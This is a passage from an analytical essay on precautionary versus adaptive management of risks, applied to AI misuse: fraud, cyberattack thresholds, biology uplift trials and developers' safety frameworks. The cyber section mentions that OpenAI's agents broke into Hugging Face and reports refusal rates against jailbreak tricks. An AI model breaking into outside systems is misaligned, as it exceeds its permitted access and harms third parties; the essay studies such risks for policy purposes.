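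The average is even more fragile than the range because a few very large products pull it upwards. In the example, the mean is three times the central estimate if errors are independent and more than 260 times if they move together. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI this way, but Bates argues in the paper that means mislead when inputs are uncertain over orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

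For a single decision, though, a forecaster should use the mean. If she thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, she should bet as if it were about 5%, not 1%, the geometric mean. Bates's warning applies to how she reports the estimate, because a reader who sees only "5%" cannot tell that it comes almost entirely from the possibility that the chance is 10%.

### Finding weak steps and ranking safeguards

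A risk model can still show which unknown to study first. If the number of attackers in the example were uncertain by a factor of 30 and the other four quantities by a factor of 3 each, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 57. Finding the exact number of attackers would reduce that to 9, while finding the exact value of one of the other quantities would reduce it only to 49. Publishing the separate estimates also lets two experts who disagree about the total see which step they disagree on.

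Estimates of safeguards' relative effects can be more reliable than estimates of total risk because shared errors cancel. Suppose one safeguard halves attackers' chance of success at a necessary step and another cuts the damage per attack by a fifth. The first prevents two and a half times as much harm whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts estimated a 1.25% risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. If both figures are three times too high, the measures would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

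The errors don't cancel if the model is wrong about the safeguard's effect, or if attackers change their route. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time by sending false invoices and could succeed 15% of the time by stealing passwords. In a model with only the invoice route, blocking that route would remove all the harm. But the attackers would switch to stealing passwords, and three-quarters of the harm would remain. An analyst should therefore add the attackers' next-best route to the model before ranking safeguards, even if she can only guess its numbers.

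## How precautionary and adaptive management decide

Forecasters' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of 200, as they did for AI-enabled epidemics, but officials still have to decide whether to permit an activity, restrict it or allow it in stages. Precautionary and adaptive management developed in environmental policy, where governments had to make rules for chemicals, fisheries and rivers before anyone could predict the effects.

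### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations Earth Summit. *Precautions & nature*, an essay in *Daedalus*, quotes its rule that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for delay but does not require a government to act. Officials who want a restriction generally still have to show that the threat is serious and that the restriction is worth its cost.

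A widely cited strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) published the meeting's statement in *The Precautionary Principle*. Under the statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

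When evidence is limited, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a country bans pesticides that poison more than one user in 1,000, and 300 people have used a new one without harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100, so nobody can yet prove whether the pesticide meets the limit. If officials have to prove that it doesn't, it will stay on sale. If the manufacturer has to prove that it does, the pesticide will stay off the market until about 2,700 more people have used it without being poisoned.

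Many countries already treat medicines this way. Raffensperger and colleagues point out that manufacturers must show a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Their own version is less strict, since a proponent could also succeed by showing that a technology is necessary and has no better alternative. One of their examples is a 1989 Massachusetts law that requires firms to look for ways to use less of some 900 industrial chemicals but lets them decide whether to adopt what they find. From 1990 to 1995, firms in the state cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their total use of toxic chemicals by 20%. Without a comparison with states that had no such law, we can't tell how much of the fall the law caused.

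### Maximin and minimax regret

Neither version of the principle ranks an official's options. Decision theorists have two rules that rank options without probabilities, as long as the official can list the possible states of the world. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses a doctor who must either keep a patient under surveillance or treat him aggressively for a disease he may not have.

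Suppose surveillance scores 100 if the patient is healthy and 0 if he is ill. Treatment cures the disease but has side effects, so it scores 70 either way. The doctor knows only that the chance of illness is between 5% and 45%. The table gives each option's average score at each end of that range.

| | 5% chance of illness | 45% chance of illness | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
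| Surveillance | 95 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| Treatment | 70 | 70 | 70 | 25 |

Under maximin, the doctor picks the option with the highest worst-case score, which is treatment. Under minimax regret, she picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice is smaller. Treatment scores 25 less than surveillance if the chance of illness is 5%, and surveillance scores 15 less than treatment if the chance is 45%, so she picks surveillance.

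Maximin can lead to strange choices because it depends only on the worst case. If the doctor knew that the chance of illness was between 0% and 31%, the worst score for surveillance would be 69. Under maximin, she would still have to treat, giving up 30 points in the best case to gain one in the worst. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but adding a third option that the doctor would never choose can reverse her ranking of the first two, because the new option may change which choice would have been best in hindsight.

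In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin only for potential catastrophes where officials cannot assign probabilities, one option has a far worse worst case than another, and avoiding that option means giving up relatively little.

When precaution is that cheap, an official who calculated expected losses across the plausible range would usually reach the same decision as one who used maximin. Similarly, the two forecasters who disagreed about AI-enabled epidemics would both buy a $10 million safeguard. Expected-loss calculations and maximin lead to different decisions when precaution is expensive, and Sunstein's argument gives maximin little support in those cases.

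He also objects that strong precaution, taken literally, forbids every option. In one of his examples, spraying the insecticide DDT threatens wildlife and possibly human health, but banning it in a country with malaria puts people at risk of infection. If a threat of harm is enough to rule out an action, a regulator can neither allow the spraying nor ban it.

A supporter of the Wingspread statement could answer that it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, so the default is not to spray. The statement also requires officials to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. But Doremus notes in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that holding back may be desirable for conservation when the question is whether to permit new damage, but causes problems where current conditions are already doing harm, as in many managed rivers and forests. Officials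 then have to estimate and compare the harms of acting and of holding back. Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against strong precaution as a general rule, but it still allows a burden of proof on particular activities that a society can do without while it waits.

### The adaptive cycle

Adaptive managers learn what an activity does by carrying it out. Raffensperger and colleagues objected to a proposed US rule for organic farming that would have let farmers use a soluble nitrogen fertiliser until nitrate levels in a nearby well had risen over two or more crop years. They argued that farmers would stop only after doing the damage. By contrast, an adaptive manager would first ask how bad two years of damage could be and whether the well would recover.

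Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, trace adaptive management to Holling and the fisheries ecologist Carl Walters. Managers first agree on their objectives and the actions open to them. They write down rival models of how the system works and use each to predict the effect of every action. Then they act, monitor the result, compare it with the predictions and shift their confidence towards the models that predicted best. They use this revised confidence to choose the next action, and repeat the cycle. From time to time they also reconsider the objectives and possible actions.

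The standard example of adaptive management is duck hunting in North America. Every year the US Fish and Wildlife Service chooses between three sets of hunting rules and a closed season. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to total duck deaths or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway, and about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Two hypotheses on each question give four models. Each summer the service weights the models by its confidence in each and combines them with the latest counts of ducks and prairie ponds to make its choice.

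It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A model's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed count, divided by the total of these products for all the models. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two models with equal weights, and this year's count is three times as probable under the first. The first model's weight rises to

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

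A second year with the same result would raise it to 90%. No single count is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates because each year's update starts from the previous year's weights.

In active adaptive management, managers choose some actions partly for what they will learn. *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law* (Biber, 2013) gives the example of a forester who wants to know whether removing dead timber after a fire helps the forest grow back. She could remove the timber from five burnt sites, leave it on five others and compare them. In passive adaptive management, she would build the best model she could from past records, use it to choose one policy for all the sites and update the model if the results differed from its predictions.

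Passive management is cheaper and more common, but it makes causes hard to separate. If the forester removed the timber at all ten sites and the trees grew back quickly, she could not tell whether the policy or a wet spring was responsible. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) describes a related problem. Managers usually intervene when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a fishery's catch normally varies around 100 tonnes and falls to 60, it will probably recover somewhat the next year even without intervention, and managers who had just restricted the nets might attribute the recovery to the restriction.

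An experiment with untreated sites guards against both mistakes. Lee accepts that it may be slow and costly, and he does not ask managers to reach the 95% confidence that is customary in academic science. The usual standard in public policy is whether a conclusion is more likely than not. He thinks the approach is worth using when managers can't achieve laboratory precision but trial and error would be too risky.

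### When learning is possible

Doremus sets three conditions for adaptive management. Managers must lack information that matters to their decision, be able to get it in time to use it, and be able to change the decision afterwards. The first is nearly always true of natural systems, so whether the approach is suitable depends mostly on the other two. She wants agencies to analyse the prospects for learning before they adopt the approach, and outside experts to review that analysis for larger programmes.

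In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine turn similar conditions into screening questions. They ask whether the decision recurs, whether it is within the manager's legal authority, whether scientists can build plausible models, and whether monitoring can test the models' predictions. If the answer to any of their questions is no, they recommend another method. They also require a fair degree of control, which managers lack when several authorities pursue different aims or when outside forces determine most of the result.

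Monitoring has to be informative as well as regular. Suppose a new rule is expected to raise a fish population by 5%, but the population varies by about 30% from year to year for other reasons. Comparing one year with the rule to one year without it would reveal almost nothing about the rule's effect. To estimate the difference to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a manager would need nearly 280 independent years under each policy. Trying the rule on several separate rivers at once would work far better.

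Adaptive management can help even when a decision can't be reversed, if similar decisions will follow. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, the approach is inappropriate for a problem that has only one decision point or an irreversible outcome. But Doremus notes that officials who issue permits to fill wetlands or bury streams face the same type of decision repeatedly. They can't restore a stream they have let a mining company bury, but they can use what happened there when they consider the next permit. This works only if society can bear each loss, so it doesn't work when the first failure could leave no chance to try again.

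Peterson, Cumming and Carpenter (2003), in *Scenario Planning*, sort methods by how uncertain the future is and how far managers can control the system.

| | Managers can control the system | Managers cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Optimal control | Hedging |
| High uncertainty | Adaptive management | Scenario planning |

Optimal control means steering a system towards the best expected result, as an engineer might do with a reservoir whose inflow she can predict well. A farmer can't control the rain but may know its usual pattern, so he can hedge by planting several crops. Where managers know little and cannot experiment, Peterson and colleagues recommend writing a few contrasting accounts of the future and looking for policies that work in all of them. They add that in systems that include people, those who take a forecast seriously may change what they do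 and so make it wrong.

This scheme adds an axis for control, which Stirling's matrix lacks. Two equally uncertain problems can call for different treatment if managers can safely experiment on one but not the other.

The scheme does not include precaution, possibly because control can change over time. Officials deciding whether to introduce a foreign fish into a lake have complete control until they release the fish, but may have almost none once it breeds. Their initial control makes the decision look suitable for adaptive management, but they would not be able to act on what they learned later. Precaution suits such cases because it means acting while they still have control.

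### A weak record in practice

Agencies and legislatures have adopted adaptive management enthusiastically, but documented successes are rare, as Doremus, Biber and the Center for Progressive Reform all report. Biber quotes Walters's own 2007 verdict that it had been "radically less successful than one would expect". Lee had already concluded that it had more influence as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems.

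Much of what agencies call adaptive management leaves out the learning. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call the usual practice "a/m-lite", a diluted form closer to improvised contingency planning. They found that American judges often endorsed the theory but were unimpressed by how agencies applied it. If the law required an agency to show that its plan would meet a standard, the agency could not satisfy a judge by promising to adjust the plan later.

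In the typical failure of adaptive management that Johnson and Pine describe, nobody writes down rival hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and no rule specifies what will change if the results disappoint. Years later the agency has plenty of data but has learned nothing it can use. Johnson and Pine blame incentives more than science, because managers are safer following procedure than running an open experiment that could publicly prove them wrong. On the Missouri River, a committee of government, tribal and private representatives advised on restoring habitat, but some members also worked outside the committee to limit what the programme could do.

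Vague promises to adjust a policy later can do more harm than good because, as Doremus warns, they give agencies an excuse to postpone unpopular limits on economic activity. For example, a regulator might permit a mine on condition that the company monitors a river, but never decide how much pollution would require the mine to close.

The duck programme is the main counterexample, and its circumstances were unusually favourable. The decision comes up every year, one agency sets the framework, biologists already ran large surveys, and a bad season is seldom disastrous. Johnson and Pine credit the programme with sustained learning about ducks since 1995, and with the discovery that its objective was poor. Managers had aimed for the largest long-term harvest, but hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt. Even so, managers have been unable to merge the programme with the separate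 programme that protects the birds' habitat.

These reviews leave open whether learning works when agencies attempt it seriously. None of them compares well-run adaptive programmes with other ways of managing similar problems, and many of the failed programmes never completed the full cycle. But a planner has to choose between institutions as they are. If agencies seldom stop an activity after monitoring reveals harm, she should discount a proposal's promise that they will.

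### Where precaution and learning agree

In a 2007 article that Ruhl and Fischman quote, Doremus argues that precaution and science do not conflict when decisions are repeated or related and there is "no 'safe' choice". Both then favour small steps designed for learning. For example, if a dammed river is losing its fish under the present flows and new flows might also harm them, precaution and the need to learn are both reasons to test a modest change and monitor the results closely.

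Precautionary and adaptive management conflict when one option is known to be safe, because any experiment then adds a risk. They can also conflict when officials have a duty to protect one thing while they learn about another. Doremus describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service was reluctant to authorise experimental high flows on the Colorado River because they might harm the Kanab ambersnail, a rare snail. Such reluctance may protect the snail, but it can also keep officials from learning what the rest of the river needs.

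### A two-period example

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an activity would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being harmful. In the first case, a harmful activity does 60 in damage each period it runs, one period of monitoring reveals the harm, and officials can then stop it completely.

If they deploy at once and monitor, the first period is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average. They continue into the second period only if the activity has proved harmless, which adds an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 13. If they wait one period for a free and conclusive study, they lose the first period's benefit and deploy in the second only if the activity is safe, so waiting is worth 9 on average.

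In the second case, the full cost of 120 becomes unavoidable as soon as deployment starts, even if officials stop after one period. They then have no reason to stop, so deploying at once is worth

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 120 = 8.

Waiting for the study is still worth 9, because officials would never start a harmful activity.

The value of waiting depends on what they learn from the study. If they learn nothing, they reach the second period with the same 10% chance and only one period of benefit left. In the first case, starting then would still be worth 10 − 6 = 4. In the second, it would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so they would never start, and waiting is worth 0.

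| | Officials can stop the harm | The full harm follows from starting |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy and monitor | 13 | 8 |
| Wait for a conclusive study | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 4 | 0 |

Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to justify waiting. In the right-hand column, officials should wait if the study will tell them what they need to know, and deploy if it won't. This assumes that they care only about the average result. If a loss of 100 would ruin society, they would need an average result higher than 8 to justify deploying.

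The example also shows how precise a forecast has to be. If officials can stop the harm, deploying beats waiting for the study as long as the chance of harm is below 1/6, or about 17%, but if they can't, the chance has to be below 1/11, or about 9%. A forecast of 10% to 15% is therefore precise enough if engineers can tell officials whether the harm can be stopped. At 1%, officials should deploy whether or not they can stop the harm, and at 30% they should wait in both cases.

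Monitoring misses some harms, and agencies do not always act on those it finds. Let d be the chance that officials both notice a harmful activity after the first period and stop it. If the harm is stoppable, deploying at once is worth 8 + 5d, while waiting for a conclusive study is worth 9. Deploying at once is therefore better if d is above 20%, which even a mediocre agency could achieve in this example. But if the harm were 90 per period, deploying at once would be worth 2 + 8d and would be better only if d were above 87.5%.

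Studies miss harms too, and this matters most when the harm is irreversible. If the study misses a harmful activity, officials will start it in the second period and suffer a net loss of 110. Precaution is better than deploying at once only if the study done during the delay catches at least 10 out of 11 harmful activities.

### What the chance to learn is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development would be irreversible and people might later learn more about its value. They showed that a planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even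 if the planner is not averse to risk.

In the irreversible case above, waiting is worth 9 with the study and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 9. Deploying is worth 8, so an official who left out the quasi-option value would value waiting at 0 and deploy when she should wait.

When officials can stop the harm, learning raises the value of waiting from 4 to 9. It also raises the value of deploying from 8 to 13, because officials can stop the activity if it proves harmful instead of running it for both periods regardless. Officials learn the same thing whether they wait or deploy, and learning adds 5 to the value of either choice, so the prospect of learning gives them no reason to delay. This is the economic case for adaptive management, and it fails if deployment destroys options that waiting would have kept.

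The argument can also count against a precaution. If a government could not recover the large sum it would spend on protective works, and would soon know whether they were needed, it has something to gain by delaying them. Each side of a dispute therefore has to compare the irreversible effects of taking an unnecessary precaution with those of delaying a necessary one, rather than simply point out that something is irreversible.

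Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich also found, in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), that the prospect of better science does not always favour precaution now, although their result is often cited in support of precaution. In their model, people decide how much to consume now of something whose total consumption over time may prove harmful. If they expect science to improve, they have a reason to consume less now, which leaves them more room to respond to bad news. But better knowledge will also help them manage the danger later, which makes restraint now less necessary. The first effect is stronger in the basic model only if people's "prudence", which measures how strongly future risk makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With a utility function that economists often use, this requires a relative risk aversion below 1, and many estimates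 are higher.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to whole technologies, with generative AI as their main example. In their model, industries adopt a technology over time while society learns whether it is prone to disaster, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Without regulation, firms adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

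That advice assumes that society will learn during the delay. If researchers can discover the danger while few industries use the technology, society gains that knowledge while giving up little of the benefit. But a slow start delays both the benefit and the discovery if only widespread use would reveal the danger, as in the bottom row of the table. A small trial is the natural compromise, but officials can learn about wider use from it only if the harm shows up at that scale.

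### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these calculations begin with a list of possible outcomes, and in a state of ignorance the list is incomplete. In a November 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski try to extend decision theory to this situation. They borrow an idea from fuzzy set theory and give each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so a decision maker can take one possibility more seriously without taking another less seriously.

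In the doctor's case, suppose weak evidence suggests a 60% chance of illness. If she counts this possibility fully, the largest regret from surveillance doubles from 15 to 30, and she switches to treatment. If she gives it a membership of 0.5, she multiplies its regret by 0.5 to get 15 and continues surveillance. Under the ordinary rule, she could only include the possibility or leave it out, and that choice alone would decide the patient's treatment.

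Dominitz and Manski then add one more state to stand for everything nobody has described. The decision maker cannot know how each option would perform in that state, but she may be willing to put limits on how much their performance would differ.

Suppose officials have described only one future, with a membership of 1, and in it a new chemical is better than an old one by 4. They judge that the old chemical would be better by between 10 and 100 in the undescribed state, which they give a membership of 0.2. If they multiply each difference by its membership and add the results, the old chemical's weighted advantage in the undescribed state is between 2 and 20. The new chemical's weighted advantage of 4 lies inside that range, so the rule gives no verdict. If the undescribed state had a membership of 0.5, the old chemical's weighted advantage would be at least 5, and they should keep it. At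 0.03, that advantage would be at most 3, and they should adopt the new chemical.

Under minimax regret, officials would choose the old chemical at a much lower membership for the undescribed state. With a membership of 0.2, the largest weighted regret from adopting the new chemical is 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 4 from keeping the old one. They would adopt the new chemical only if they gave the undescribed state a membership below 0.04.

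This version of the precautionary principle is more careful than Rio's or Wingspread's because it requires officials to state how much worse an unpleasant surprise could be and how seriously they take the possibility. The paper follows an earlier argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that precaution makes sense if one option is well understood, the other depends heavily on unknowns, and most surprises are bad. A sceptic should question the last condition. If the new chemical might also bring large unforeseen benefits, officials could no longer assume that the old one would do better in the undescribed state.

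Nobody can measure these quantities, and Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that decision makers may find it hard to assign a degree of membership to a state they cannot describe. They plan to test whether people find the idea useful. The regret rule has a particular weakness in its limit on the worst surprise. If officials raised that limit from 100 to 10,000, they would reject the new chemical at any membership above 0.0004, so anyone who could imagine a large enough loss could block almost anything. Engineers can calculate a ceiling on the damage from some physical hazards, which gives the limit a basis in evidence, but for other risks officials have to defend it by argument.

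## What the two approaches advise on AI misuse

To choose between precaution and adaptive management, officials need to know how often a harm recurs, how soon they would notice it and whether they could undo it. These differ greatly between kinds of misuse. Fraudsters strike every day, and most individual frauds cost little relative to the size of the economy. Hackers also strike often, but they change their methods once a defence works. Nobody has a usable record of chemical or biological attacks that AI made possible.

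### Fraud and deepfakes

Banks see enough fraud to test safeguards against it. Suppose a bank handles a million payments to new recipients each month, and about 200 of them are frauds. It picks half the payments at random, delays them by four hours and warns the customers. If 60 frauds succeed among the delayed payments and 100 among the rest, the gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bank has stopped about 40 frauds by delaying 500,000 payments. At $10,000 per fraud, that saves 80 cents per delayed payment, and the bank can judge whether this saving justifies the inconvenience to its customers.

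The bank doesn't need to know which callers used a cloned voice, so the lack of a full count of deepfakes matters less here than in forecasting. But fraudsters will adapt, perhaps by coaching victims to sit through the delay. The bank should exempt a small random group of payments from the delay to see when the delay stops working. Its figures will also overstate the benefit to society if the fraudsters move to another bank. The World Internet Conference recommends that platforms and institutions coordinate on such harms to spot similar incidents early, warn people at risk and help victims get redress.

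Precaution has a smaller role, mainly through limits that add little work for legitimate users. A company that sells voice cloning could ask for proof that the speaker consents, which would take an honest customer a minute. A ban on voice cloning would also deny it to people who have lost their own voices.

Elections are an exception because a correction after the vote comes too late. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and the platform removed it after people reported it. Platforms and electoral authorities therefore have to agree on rules for such cases beforehand.

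### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Where a single attack could do enormous damage, developers cannot wait for attacks to happen and then count them. Most have turned to thresholds instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for computing power, capability and risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate training compute early, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

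A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best type of threshold in principle, because they concern the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine whether a system should be released, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI system would exceed it, and then test for that capability.

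Suppose 100 novices try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success is about 0.1% a year. If society will accept an increase of 0.05 percentage points, the capability threshold is the point at which AI multiplies a novice's chance by 1.5. Testers can try to measure that multiplier, but they can't run an experiment to find out how many people want to make a weapon. The threshold still depends on a guess about that number. With 1,000 such novices, the same increase in risk would allow a multiplier of only 1.05.

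A capability threshold is precautionary because developers must add safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability, before anyone has used it to do harm. It is also adaptive because developers can move the threshold and change the safeguards as they learn from tests and attempted attacks. This flexibility can be a weakness if a company moves a threshold because it has become inconvenient.

### Cyberattack and OpenAI's Critical level

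Developers can measure a model's cybersecurity capabilities fairly well, but they can't predict how attackers will use them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for these capabilities. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Critical models also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

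In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. Acting on such doubt is precautionary because the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, after the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack.

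Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is close to what adaptive management recommends, because OpenAI can widen access if the testers cause no trouble and withdraw it if they do.

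Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. That cuts failures by almost four-fifths, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at the new failure rate would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, and on monitoring accounts over time.

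Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and many of the people it interrupted would probably be defenders, because their work looks most like an attack.

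Restricting access is most useful if defenders use the time to repair flaws. If they repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week, an eight-week head start lets them repair 57% before attackers get similar tools. At 3% a week, they repair only 22%. A developer who delays a release should therefore track how fast defenders are repairing flaws.

### A biology trial that both sides can cite

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose results Parry and colleagues' forecasters had overestimated. The trial is the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused.

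The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

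Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

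A relaxed reader can point out that AI did not help more people finish, even without safety classifiers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and those with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

A cautious reader can point out that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. She might also worry that five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet.

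The trial cannot settle the dispute because its interval includes both the possibility that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.4 and the possibility that it multiplies it by 2.6. An effect of 1.4 would be just under the limit of 1.5 in the earlier example. An effect of 2.6 would add 0.16 percentage points to the yearly risk, more than three times the accepted increase.

The models also dated from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They conclude that policy on biological misuse should adapt to the results of repeated experiments instead of relying on one judgement about current models.

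AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial that tests only beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

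### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Its Responsible Scaling Policy relies on capability thresholds, but when it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported Hong and colleagues' trial to get better evidence and found the results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies end. When in doubt, it has applied the stricter safeguards.

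The policy now has two levels for these weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model is at CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

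Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026), and calls the change a clarification. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the model would have reached CB-2 under the old wording.

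Developers need to revise badly drafted thresholds as they learn, but when a revision comes just before a difficult case, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has learned something or wants to avoid a restriction. Publishing the change, as Anthropic did, helps. Having an independent reviewer apply the old and new definitions to the next model would help more. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later decision, found that Anthropic depended on labour-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every new model.

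### What the EU asks developers to estimate

The AI Act requires measures to manage the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models to take account of each risk's severity and probability. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words, and to set out in advance which risks they would accept. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind that date.

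The date is the more useful of the two forecasts because the EU's AI Office can check it. If a company expects to reach a level in 2029 and reaches it in 2027, the office can see the error and give less weight to the company's next forecast. It can't check an estimate that the risk of a biological attack is "low" in this way, and experts' figures for such an attack differ by a factor of 200.

Companies had done little to define acceptable risk before the code took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" without giving any measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

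### Access that a developer can withdraw

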